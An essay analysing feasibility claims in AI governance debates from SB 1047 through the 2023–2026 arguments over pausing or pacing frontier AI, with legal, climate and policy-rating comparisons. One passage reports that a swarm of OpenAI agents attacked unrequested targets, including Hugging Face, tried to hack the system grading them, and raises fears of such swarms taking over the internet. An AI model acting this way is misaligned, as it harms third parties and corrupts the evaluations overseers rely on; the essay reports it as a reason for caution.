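Companies know more than anyone else about what their engineers can do, and they also have an interest in the answer. Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, a company best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, when he wrote that SB 1047 "requires the impossible from open-source developers". The same article says developers couldn't give the assurances the bill required "without restricting access to models altogether", which means they could comply by not publishing their models.

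Brooks's complaint reflects a real technical limit, since a company that gives away a file can't control what strangers do with it. But the company could keep control by not publishing the file, and that choice is its own. It could accurately say, "We can't meet this requirement and keep releasing our models openly, and we want to keep releasing them openly." A legislator who hears this can ask how valuable open release is, but might simply drop a requirement described as impossible.

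Brooks also objected to a duty to trace an AI system's actions back to the underlying model. The April text and the committee's June summary both required this only "to the extent reasonably possible". A developer of open models could have argued that it could reasonably trace very little when the files were on other people's computers, but Brooks feared that nobody would know what such words meant until a jury decided.

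One way to test a company's claim that something is impossible is to check whether a competitor already does it. Some companies offer their models only through their own servers, which shows that restricting access is possible but not that it would suit Stability AI's business. Another test is to ask the company's engineers and lobbyists separately. The disputed accounts of what Nvidia thought about location checks show why their answers might differ.

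### Hirschman's futility thesis

The economist Albert Hirschman described similar arguments in his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*. A passage quoted in the blog post *Reactionary rhetoric* lists three standard ways of attacking reform. The *perversity thesis* is that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. The *futility thesis* is that it will fail to "make a dent". The *jeopardy thesis* is that it will endanger something valuable already achieved.

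All three arguments appear in the debate about AI. The computer scientist Andrew Ng makes the futility argument in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, saying that SB 1047 would fail to make AI meaningfully safer because it regulates the technology instead of its applications. Li's defence of open-source software is close to the jeopardy thesis. Koonin uses both futility and perversity when he calls some approaches to governance "not merely futile but counterproductive".

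Strictly, the futility thesis is that a reform would achieve nothing even if a government adopted it. People reach this conclusion when they treat an imperfect measure as useless. Infeasibility is a different objection. Koonin's "futile" covers both, since he thinks states wouldn't accept a comprehensive treaty for long and nobody could catch them cheating while it lasted. Separating the two helps because a treaty that states won't sign may need better terms, while one that they would sign and secretly break needs better detection.

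Identifying an objection as a futility argument doesn't refute it, because some laws do achieve nothing. The New York Review of Books describes Hirschman as showing that such objections are "often wrong", which implies that they are sometimes right. According to the Russian publisher's summary of *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, Hirschman's final chapter shows reformers using similar moves against conservatives. Proponents who say that only political will is missing are also using a stock claim in place of an argument.

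### When a refusal outlasts a technical limit

Critics can reply that calling an obstacle "merely political" is also misleading, because it suggests that the obstacle is minor or temporary. A refusal may last longer than any gap in the technology. Koonin calls the problem of self-interest "historically persistent", but thinks our poor understanding of how AI systems work is probably not permanent. So he wants governments to fund research on interpreting these systems, which he says could make oversight easier.

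The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is an earlier example. It opened for signature in 1996, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could verify compliance. The treaty's monitoring network has since detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced. By 2025 the United States still hadn't ratified the treaty, and it wasn't in force. In AI, methods for detecting training went from almost nothing in 2024 to several working prototypes in 2026.

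The critics are right that soft constraints can change but nothing guarantees that they will change soon. For someone planning the next five years, a refusal that will probably last twenty years is as much of an obstacle as a technology that will take twenty years to develop. Proponents who expect such a refusal to end sooner should say what would end it, such as an election, an accident or a better inspection system.

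Recording the obstacle as a refusal is still worthwhile. An unwilling government can change its policy within weeks, but a missing technology cannot be developed that quickly, and a government that could agree but won't has no right to use its own refusal as an excuse. Being specific does not weaken the critics' case. "China is unlikely to admit foreign inspectors before 2040, whatever the technology" is a strong objection to a treaty that depends on inspectors, and unlike "verification is impossible", it leaves open whether China would accept a treaty that relied on satellites.

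## The argument over pausing or slowing AI, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and no leading lab agreed. Some people have since called a pause impossible or untenable, and others perfectly achievable, often without specifying who would have to do what.

PauseAI argues from precedents that include the Montreal Protocol, after which emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by more than 99%; the conventions on biological and chemical weapons; and a 1978 ban on weather warfare. It also cites the United Nations' 2005 declaration against human cloning. That declaration isn't binding, but about 60 countries have since banned cloning at least in part, and nobody has verified that a human has been cloned.

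These precedents are evidence of political feasibility, since they show that governments sometimes give up a technology together. But some of these technologies were easier to give up than AI would be. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and few governments expected to gain much from cloning people. Governments also don't always comply with the treaties they sign. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

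PauseAI also claims that a ban in the United States, or even just in California, would be enough at first, because the rest of the world is far behind. Such a ban would not need any foreign government's consent, but it would work only as long as the American lead lasts.

### "Just not possible" and "fundamentally untenable"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected a pause in both 2025 and 2026, but over the same period he came to favour slowing down. In an interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison, published on 6 August 2025 as *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said that stopping the technology was "just not possible" because geopolitical adversaries would keep building it and because he faced opposition backed by trillions of dollars of capital if he proposed even slight restraint.

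Both reasons concern political feasibility. Foreign governments and investors could accept a pause, but Amodei expected them to refuse, which supports "very unlikely" better than "not possible". He treated desirability separately, saying he would accept 9% economic growth instead of 10% to insure against AI's risks. After ten years, that would leave the economy about 9% smaller than it would otherwise be.

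Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed a longer statement, a 38-page essay that came out on 26 January. In it, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He gave several reasons, which belong under different headings:

- The recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. This is a claim about effectiveness, because the company could hold back but would achieve little.
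- If democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, because AI has such great economic and military value. This is a political forecast.
- No meaningful enforcement mechanism exists. This is partly technical and partly organizational, since enforcement needs both detectors and people to act on what they find.

The simplicity of the method for building powerful AI is less of an obstacle to slowing it than it sounds, because the method requires an enormous amount of computing power. Amodei's essay relies on this in its path to a "slight moderation", in which democracies deny chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies, gain a lead of a few years, and use some of that time to build AI more carefully. So Amodei did think democracies could slow a rival without its consent, at least until it could make enough chips of its own.

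Amodei added that American policymakers had largely rejected even these measures because there was so much money to be made from AI, but he kept advocating them. If he can support export controls despite their poor political prospects, then poor prospects alone are not a reason to reject a pause. He must also argue that a pause is much less likely than export controls, or that trying for one would do harm.

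### Anthropic's conditions for a verified slowdown

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which is mainly about recursive self-improvement but also gives a more detailed account of what a pause would need. It reports that by May the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. It then says the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic expects it would also slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so.

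The paper's conditions for a pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop on the same terms, and each lab to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic considers even detection difficult, though it is a lower standard than verification. For example, a power meter might show that a data centre is training something without showing whether the rules allow it.

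Anthropic leaves open the possibility of a pause. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify limits on a complex technology, but warns that such arrangements took decades and that AI leaves less time. Negotiating that treaty took about six years, so "decades" must include the time spent building experience and trust beforehand.

According to the paper, one company could pause immediately, though this would mostly change which company was in the lead. A unilateral pause is therefore technically, organizationally and politically feasible for a company that wants one, but Anthropic objects that it wouldn't accomplish much.

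Later that month, Goldstein (2026) listed five obstacles to such an agreement in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. They are the shortage of time, the differences between AI and earlier arms control, the need to verify every developer, the need to involve chipmakers, and China. The table below sorts Goldstein's obstacles and Anthropic's conditions by what would have to change.

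| Obstacle | Sense of feasibility |
|---|---|
| Developers can hide training runs more easily than missile silos, and the equipment has many other uses | Technical |
| Inspectors must account for every frontier developer in the world | Technical to find them, organizational to inspect them |
| Inspection systems and trust take a long time to build | Organizational for the systems, political for the trust |
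| Someone must decide when a pause starts and ends, and who has broken it | Organizational to run, political to agree on |
| Chip designers and manufacturers must take part | Political, and technical if their chips need monitoring devices |
| A developer that cheats could take the lead | Political |
| China may not join | Political |

Goldstein says that Anthropic acknowledges the first four obstacles, but this is a stretch for the one about chipmakers. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's statement that the availability of compute would determine the pace of progress, but Anthropic was describing a future in which AI systems build their own successors, not listing reasons why a pause is hard. If compute sets the pace, governments can slow AI by controlling a small number of suppliers. Goldstein is right that a pause would be infeasible without such control, but that doesn't show governments couldn't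 obtain it.

Goldstein adds a fifth obstacle, China, which Anthropic's paper never mentions. Goldstein thinks a global pause is unachievable without Beijing, which follows if "global" includes China. The forecast that China will refuse is less well supported, because Goldstein offers little evidence that China's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to blunt America's advantage. Goldstein still favours a collective effort despite the steep odds and so, unlike Koonin, does not infer "impossible" from "unlikely".

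### The letter of 28 July

The employees' statement "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July. More than 1,300 people had signed it by the time the Institute for Progress analysed it. The institute reads the letter as claiming that frontier companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good way to address them. None of these claims is a forecast that the United States or China would use the option.

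The letter's request for new "technical and governance tools" implies that the existing ones aren't good enough. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the US government needs essentially no further preparation to require American companies to pace themselves. These positions are compatible because the letter is about international pacing and the group's claim is only about American companies.

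A commenter replied to the AI Futures Project that no law lets anyone make companies do research more slowly. Legal authority is a question of organizational feasibility until someone asks Congress for more of it, when it becomes a political one. Goldstein notes that the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic in June to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two most recent frontier models, so existing law may reach further than the commenter thought. But that order restricted access to finished models, and slowing research would probably need a new statute.

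Governments may also have to act before anyone has built the right institutions. *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a forum post, predicts that there won't be years to set up a technical bureaucracy that understands how to verify compute limits, and that the president will instead make critical decisions quickly with whatever is available. If that is right, the letter's request matters even to people who doubt that a deal is coming, because the response to it would affect what the president has available. The Institute for Progress recommends using the existing US–China talks on AI to prepare verification measures.

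### September: evaluators inside the companies

On 8 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, rejected a pause at a public event. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to the Center for American Progress (2026). China's refusal would be a reason for the United States not to pause alone, but Bessent treated it as making a pause impossible. He was due to lead the American side in AI talks with China, so he was better placed than almost anyone to find out what the Chinese would accept.

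Four days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for AI companies to slow down. Amodei says two developments convinced him:

- AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.
- A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

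He also explains that he saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because researchers couldn't have used the extra time well. The models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

These are reasons to think that slowing down had become more desirable and more effective, but not that China had become more willing to slow down or that cheating had become easier to catch. Amodei therefore changed his mind mostly about how much a slowdown would be worth, and its greater value is a legitimate reason to pursue it even if it is difficult.

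It is less clear how far he reversed himself. In January he thought that AI more capable than any human might be only one or two years away. An extra year or two could double that time, which most people would call a substantial slowdown. But the January essay had already proposed using part of a few years' lead to proceed more carefully, so the September plan is closer to the earlier one than the phrase "fundamentally untenable" suggests. The new plan mainly added explicit limits on the rate of progress and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

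The plan has three steps, each requiring agreement among more parties than the last. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

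Some of the companies responded favorably. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing down. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to the whole industry, argued for running "as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Musk's and Altman's statements suggest that not every competitor would refuse to slow down, but they are weak evidence that any would do it, since neither statement commits a company to act.

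Amodei calls the embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. One organization he suggests is METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Like the whole-lab inspection that Choussat and Khoja propose, the scheme needs little new technology, so most doubts about it are organizational.

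Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a dilemma about evaluators' pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators earning $80,000 for similar work at the next desk would eventually apply to join the company. If they earned as much as its employees, Karpf expects the money would come from people who have invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares the result to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron.

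Banking regulators have partly solved this dilemma. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gets most of its money from mandatory fees on those banks. A similar levy on AI companies could pay for evaluators without letting any company choose or dismiss them. The evaluators would probably still earn less than they could at frontier companies, so some would leave.

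Karpf's point about legal force is harder to answer. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf points out that banks admit them because the government requires it. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The September essay called on governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies. Until a government requires them, a company can end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, which is when outsiders would most need it.

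Evaluators also can't see a secret project at another site or enter a Chinese company without permission. They could make domestic pacing easier to verify, but they don't provide the international verification that Anthropic described in June.

### November: "both infeasible and undesirable"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) says he continues to think that pausing is infeasible and undesirable. Of his three reasons, only the danger of authoritarian states building AI first could bear on feasibility.

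He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He must therefore think the company can stop, and its June paper says outright that it can. "Infeasible" then has to mean that the others wouldn't stop too, but readers can't tell that from the word alone.

Amodei's word "undesirable" is harder to reconcile with the June paper, in which Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably did. The fear of authoritarian states getting ahead wouldn't apply to a pause that China had joined and inspectors could verify. Amodei may mean only that a pause would be a mistake now, without verification, which is consistent with the paper. If he means that even a verified worldwide pause would be undesirable, his view seems to conflict with it.

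The essay's proposals have more legal force than the September plan. A law would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators, which partly meets Karpf's objection. The government could also block dangerous training or releases. To stop AI from improving itself too quickly, companies would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

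Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Progress on the hotline is modest evidence that the two governments can agree on something about AI, but not that either would accept a pause, which would require them to give up far more.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz disagrees about how much those precautions would achieve, and doubts that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable.

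### How much time a slowdown would buy

Eli Lifland quantified that disagreement in a reply for the AI Futures Project dated 1 December. The group modelled how long waiting periods would delay two milestones. It also considered a 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic has said it will try as an experiment.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
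|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from wide ranges. The 60–90 day estimates also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime.

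If the model is roughly right, the waiting period alone would add far less than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. His other proposals, especially the power to block models, would have to supply the rest. Lifland supports that power but expects contested judgement calls, because the science of assessing AI risks is still immature. The group would prefer to cap the compute that companies use for AI research. A cap would be simpler to administer, since officials would mostly count chip-hours instead of deciding whether a model was safe enough.

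Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China. So Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. The United States could therefore start the pause without China's consent, but would need it for the pause to last. The plan also depends on an American government being willing to start the pause, which is a large political assumption.

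These estimates help show whether pausing and pacing are different proposals. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a given jurisdiction. By that definition, a pause is an extreme form of pacing. A complete six-month halt to AI research would delay both milestones by about six months, not much more than the five months a waiting period might add before the second.

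The length of a proposed delay can change whose consent it needs. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States leads China by eight months. American companies could accept a five-month delay and still be ahead, even if China didn't slow down. They could stay ahead through a two-year delay only if China also slowed down, by choice or because others slowed it. Amodei can therefore consistently think that some pacing is feasible but a long pause isn't. It would help if both sides stated how long a delay they had in mind and how long they thought the American lead was.

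A pause may be technically easier to verify than pacing, even though it is politically harder to adopt. If a pause banned all large training runs, inspectors who found one would know it was a violation. The waiting period under pacing allows training and many uses of the new model, so inspectors would need access to the company's internal records to find out whether anyone was using it for forbidden research.

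### Whether a pause could win support

After Anthropic's June paper, people on an AI safety forum argued about whether anyone had shown that a pause was infeasible. One participant thought Anthropic justified its research by presuming that a global stop was infeasible, and asked where anyone had seriously defended that view. Another knew of no careful argument for it, but thought a pause was so plainly difficult that its advocates should have to produce a workable plan. When someone else asked whether "infeasible" meant infeasible even with the will to do it, or took politics into account, it turned out that politics was included.

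Another participant complained that most people reach a conclusion about the politics in five minutes or less, and that donors had put hundreds of millions of dollars into technical safety work but at most a few million into advocacy. The participant gave no source for those figures, but reasonably proposed that people on opposite sides investigate the political question together. Such a project could test how voters respond to different versions of a pause. It would have more trouble predicting what China's leaders would do, because researchers can't poll them.

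In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht opposes a pause but says a government could enact one, because AI depends on huge data centres and a complex supply chain that governments could shut down at great cost. The essay responds partly to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would stop data centre construction.

Leicht focuses on which version of a pause would pass. A pause has supporters on the left and right wings of the two parties, and ideas with that backing have rarely won the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate. If a pause did pass, Leicht expects politicians to take the quick domestic victory and leave an international treaty for later. The treaty is the least politically feasible part of the plan, and without it, chips, money and researchers would move abroad. A single country that refused to join could become a haven for AI development.

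The argument combines a political forecast with a judgement about effects. If a worldwide pause would do 100 units of good and a US-only pause 20 units of harm, campaigning would be worthwhile only if the worldwide pause were at least a fifth as likely as the US-only one. Leicht evidently thinks it is much less likely than that. PauseAI would reject the premise that a US-only pause does harm.

*contra leicht on ai pauses* objects that Leicht assumes the politics of AI will stay much as they are, although public concern is growing quickly. Its other main objection is that national security officials would oppose a US-only pause, and that the president would veto it or negotiate an international one instead.

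In the comments, Leicht answers that those officials would have to be powerful enough to delay a popular law through months or years of negotiations, but not powerful enough to stop it. This is a good answer because it shows how much has to go right. But Leicht's own scenario has a similar weakness, because campaigners worried about catastrophe would have to be strong enough to help pass a pause but too weak to influence its contents. Leicht replies that groups worried about jobs and about big technology companies have larger constituencies, which makes this combination more plausible than it first appears.

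Leicht also claimed that radical demands couldn't make moderates look reasonable, because no moderates were offering a gentler version of the pause. Amodei arguably offers one in his essays on pacing, but he is a chief executive, and Leicht was writing about senators. It is also hard to tell whether the protests influenced Amodei, since the reasons he gives are about the technology.

### The main claims compared

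| Claim | Sense | Evidence offered | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments can agree to a pause (PauseAI) | Political | Polls, and treaties on other technologies | A refusal by the US or China of a specific, verifiable offer |
| Stopping is "just not possible" (Amodei, August 2025) | Political | Adversaries and investors would oppose it | China or major investors accepting binding limits |
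| Substantial slowing is "untenable" (Amodei, January 2026) | Political, technical and organizational | Rivals' incentives, and no means of enforcement | Inspections that reliably catch a state trying to cheat |
| A verified pause would be very hard to arrange (Anthropic, June 2026) | All three | Training is easy to hide, and earlier inspection systems took decades | A successful trial in which rival labs verify each other's compliance |
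| The US "can't" pause because China won't (Bessent, September 2026) | Political | A forecast of China's refusal | China's answer to a formal proposal |
| Embedded evaluators can verify pacing (Amodei, September 2026) | Organizational | Supervisors who work inside banks | A record of the violations they found or missed, and of how many left to join the companies |
| Pausing is "undesirable" (Amodei, November 2026) | Desirability | AI's benefits, and confidence that companies can build it safely | Safety research failing to keep up even with slower progress |
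| The US should pause first and then negotiate (Lifland, December 2026) | Desirability, resting on a political forecast | Safety may take many years, and a pause would show China that the US is serious | Faster progress on safety, or a Chinese refusal after a sincere American offer |
| A US-only pause is likelier than a treaty and would backfire (Leicht) | Political, then effectiveness | Who supports the bill, and how AI companies could move abroad | A bill that takes effect only once other countries join, with 60 votes in the Senate |

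## Ways of stating and rating feasibility that keep the questions apart

Lawyers and climate scientists distinguished kinds of feasibility long before debates about AI treaties began. AI governance researchers have begun to do the same, with mixed results.

### Feasibility tests in law

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires limits on toxic substances at work that protect employees "to the extent feasible". In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court read "feasible" as "capable of being done" and held that regulators didn't have to weigh a limit's costs against its benefits. Appeals courts divide feasibility into two tests. A 1980 decision about lead in workplace air gives the usual version:

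- A limit is *technologically feasible* if there is a reasonable possibility that the typical firm in an industry can develop and install controls that meet it in most of its operations.
- A limit is *economically feasible* if the costs probably won't threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure, even if some marginal firms close.

These tests specify whose ability matters and how much success is enough. A company can't defeat a limit just by showing that its own factory would miss it. Regulators can also require controls that nobody has finished developing, and the lead rule gave primary smelters ten years to comply. In 1974, plastics manufacturers said they couldn't meet a strict new limit on vinyl chloride, a gas that causes liver cancer. A court upheld the limit anyway, and the industry soon met it at a much lower cost than it had predicted.

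The drawback is that regulators need evidence for each test in each industry. In 1992 an appeals court struck down an entire rule that set limits for 428 substances, partly because the regulators had argued for feasibility too generally. Congress's auditors found in 2012 that a new workplace safety standard took more than seven years on average. The two tests also leave out organizational feasibility, such as whether the government has enough inspectors.

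The Clean Air Act went further and let governments demand what was not yet feasible. In *Union Electric Co. v. EPA* (1976), an electricity company in St. Louis objected that it could not meet Missouri's limits on sulphur dioxide. The Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not reject a state's plan for being technologically or economically infeasible. Congress had meant to force companies to develop controls that "might at the time appear to be economically or technologically infeasible".

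Feasibility still mattered at other stages. A state could consider it when writing its plan, and a company could ask the state for an exemption. The ruling only stopped companies from blocking a plan at the EPA by arguing that existing technology couldn't meet it. This approach works when engineers could build the required device if they had to, but it is risky when they can't. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the ruling but warned that shutting off a city's electricity could harm public health more than the pollution would.

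Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act uses feasibility in a third way. Companies whose AI systems generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". This phrase limits how good the marking must be, but companies must still mark the output unless an exception applies, such as the one for routine editing tools. A company can't leave text unmarked on the grounds that paraphrasing can remove a watermark.

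Under this wording, an imperfect method is not an excuse for doing nothing. It also refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so the requirement should become stricter as the technology improves, whereas the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act refers to techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment. But Article 50(2) also takes implementation costs into account, so "technically feasible" there depends on cost as well as on what engineers can do.

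### Scoring climate scenarios

In its 2018 report on limiting global warming to 1.5°C, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assessed options such as wind power on six dimensions of feasibility. These dimensions correspond only roughly to the three senses used for AI governance.

| IPCC dimension | What it covers | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Geophysical | Physical potential and scarce resources | Technical |
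| Technological | Whether a technology is mature and can grow | Technical |
| Economic | Costs and economic viability | Part of all three |
| Socio-cultural | Public acceptance and changes in behaviour | Political |
| Institutional | The capacity of institutions | Organizational |
| Ecological | Environmental benefits and harms | Desirability |

In 2021 Elina Brutschin and colleagues adapted this scheme to whole scenarios, which are computer-modelled paths for the world's energy, land and economy. They left out the ecological dimension because they thought it concerned desirability. For the other five, they chose 24 indicators and set thresholds for medium and high concern, using historical data and published research. They then scored each scenario decade by decade. For example, a scenario raises medium concern if wind's share of electricity grows by more than 10 percentage points in a decade,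 and high concern if it grows by more than 20.

Among scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C, the institutional dimension raised the most concern, because many scenarios assumed rapid emissions cuts in regions whose governments seemed unlikely to manage them. The technological dimension raised few concerns, so checking only the technology would have missed the main problem. The socio-cultural dimension also looked fairly easy, but that result was the least certain because many scenarios reported little relevant data.

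Scoring by decade also shows when the difficulties occur. Early action causes more disruption at first, while delay leads to greater and more persistent difficulties later. An AI proposal could also become easier to carry out over time. Chip inspections, for instance, might be hard to staff in their first two years but routine by the tenth.

The scheme doesn't forecast whether governments will adopt the policies in a scenario. A country can have excellent institutions and still elect a government that opposes climate policy.

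### Judging political feasibility from past cases

Jewell and Cherp, in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, build on Gilabert and Lawford-Smith and ask what is supposed to be feasible, when and where, and for whom. They compare an action's economic and political costs with the capacity of the people and institutions that would bear them. They estimate both by looking at where governments have taken similar actions before.

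Their best example is the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose members promise to phase out conventional coal power. More than 50 countries, cities and states had joined, but this is weaker evidence that a phase-out is politically feasible than it sounds, because the pledges covered less than 1% of the future emissions expected from the world's existing coal plants. Most members had plants more than 35 years old and got less than 20% of their electricity from coal. In China, which had almost half the world's coal power, plants averaged 12 years old and supplied about 70% of electricity, so the pledges were little evidence of what China would do.

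Similarly, if 50 countries without frontier AI developers signed a treaty against training larger models, their signatures would be weak evidence that the United States or China would sign. Better evidence would come from cases in which governments gave up something of comparable value.

Comparisons with past cases can make something look more or less feasible than it is. Jewell and Cherp describe a dispute in which one side cites the rapid growth of nuclear power in France and Sweden in the 1970s and 1980s, and the other cites its slow growth worldwide in recent years. Neither side asks which countries today resemble those in its examples. Patterns also have exceptions. Most countries that introduced nuclear power were politically stable and had economies larger than $50 billion, but India's nuclear weapons programme led Pakistan to build a plant when its economy was $13 billion and it had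 recently been through a violent change of regime.

Jewell and Cherp object that people who focus on benefits and motives confuse desirability with feasibility. The objection is fair when someone assumes that a worthwhile policy will pass. But a forecast of whether a policy will be adopted has to include motives as well as capacity. The United States is better able to pause AI development than most countries are to phase out coal, but it may still refuse.

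### Twenty mechanisms for governing AI in use

Samar Ansari's second study, *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, covers 20 mechanisms that apply when people use a finished model. They include filtering a model's output and limiting how many requests a customer can send. Ansari rates each mechanism separately in three respects:

- *Readiness* runs from currently deployable to speculative. Fifteen mechanisms are deployable, two are near-term, two require research and one is speculative.
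- *Resistance to adversaries* covers 12 cases. The adversary may be the model's developer, the company that deploys it, a user, or someone who retrains it, and may have low, medium or high resources.
- *Fit* describes how useful a mechanism would be in national regulation, in agreements between countries, in industry self-regulation, and in the rules that cloud platforms set for their customers. A mechanism can be a main lever, supporting, irrelevant or blocked.

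| Mechanism | Readiness | Adversary cases handled adequately | National regulation | Agreement between countries | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering outputs | Deployable | 2 of 12 | Lever | Supporting | Supporting |
| Signing the instructions an AI agent sends to other software | Deployable | 5 of 12 | Supporting | Lever | Supporting |
| Showing a model's written reasoning | Deployable | 2 of 12 | Supporting | Supporting | Lever |
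| Using secure hardware to attest which model is running | Near-term | 2 of 12 | Supporting | Lever | Blocked |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output | Requires R&D | 0 of 12 | Irrelevant | Supporting | Blocked |

"15 of 20 are deployable" is a poor summary because the ratings depend on the adversary. Thirteen mechanisms are rated adequate against a user with few resources. None is rated adequate against a state that runs a model on its own computers, and only three offer even partial protection. A regulator worried about ordinary misuse could therefore reasonably find the study encouraging, while a treaty negotiator would find it discouraging. A low count isn't always a weakness, though, since some adversary cases don't apply to every mechanism.

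The separate ratings also help identify the remedy. Hardware attestation is rated "blocked" under self-regulation because an independent body has to check the attestations, and Ansari defines self-regulation as lacking one. A certification authority might solve that problem, but more engineering wouldn't.

Ansari counts a mechanism as deployable if a major provider already sells the underlying technology, which is a low bar for readiness. Reporting the results of model evaluations qualifies, for example, although the reports depend on the developer's honesty. Ansari's product survey, from May, includes OpenAI's Evals platform among its evidence that such reporting is deployable, but the platform was due to shut down on 30 November 2026. Changes like this are a good reason to date every readiness rating.

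The ratings for fit partly depend on those for readiness. Zero-knowledge proofs are rated "irrelevant" to national regulators mainly because nobody can yet produce them at a practical cost for frontier models. If engineers solved that problem, both ratings would change, so treating them as two separate objections counts one problem twice.

Political feasibility has no rating. Calling output filters a "lever" for national regulation means that a regulator with the necessary authority could use them, but leaves open whether a legislature would grant that authority. Ansari acknowledges that political constraints are separate from technical readiness, and that people who support oversight of training may not support monitoring what individuals ask a chatbot.

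### What an average can hide

In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) combine questions that Ansari separates. They propose scoring a country's AI laws, strategies and guidance as a whole on 25 criteria in five equally weighted categories. One category, "Effectiveness and Feasibility", has six equally weighted criteria: institutional capacity, clarity, enforceability, measurability, resources and incentives. Scores run from 1 (the provision is absent) to 5 (the documents specify it fully).

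In this invented example, country A has excellent rules but no institution to carry them out, while country B has reasonably good provisions of every kind.

| Criterion | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional capacity | 1 | 4 |
| Clarity | 5 | 4 |
| Enforceability | 5 | 4 |
| Measurability | 5 | 4 |
| Resources | 5 | 4 |
| Incentives | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Country A gets the higher average, though nobody there could run the scheme. The missing institution alone makes the scheme unworkable, but the lowest possible score is 1, and the other scores make up for it. Because each of these six criteria has only a thirtieth of the total weight, a fall from 5 to 1 on institutional capacity lowers a country's overall score by only 0.13.

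If the scores were converted to a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplied, country A would get zero. That is the right result when every component is essential, as in the probability formula for location checks, but too harsh when components can replace one another, as grants and tax breaks can. Reporting the lowest score next to the average is a simple precaution that works in both cases.

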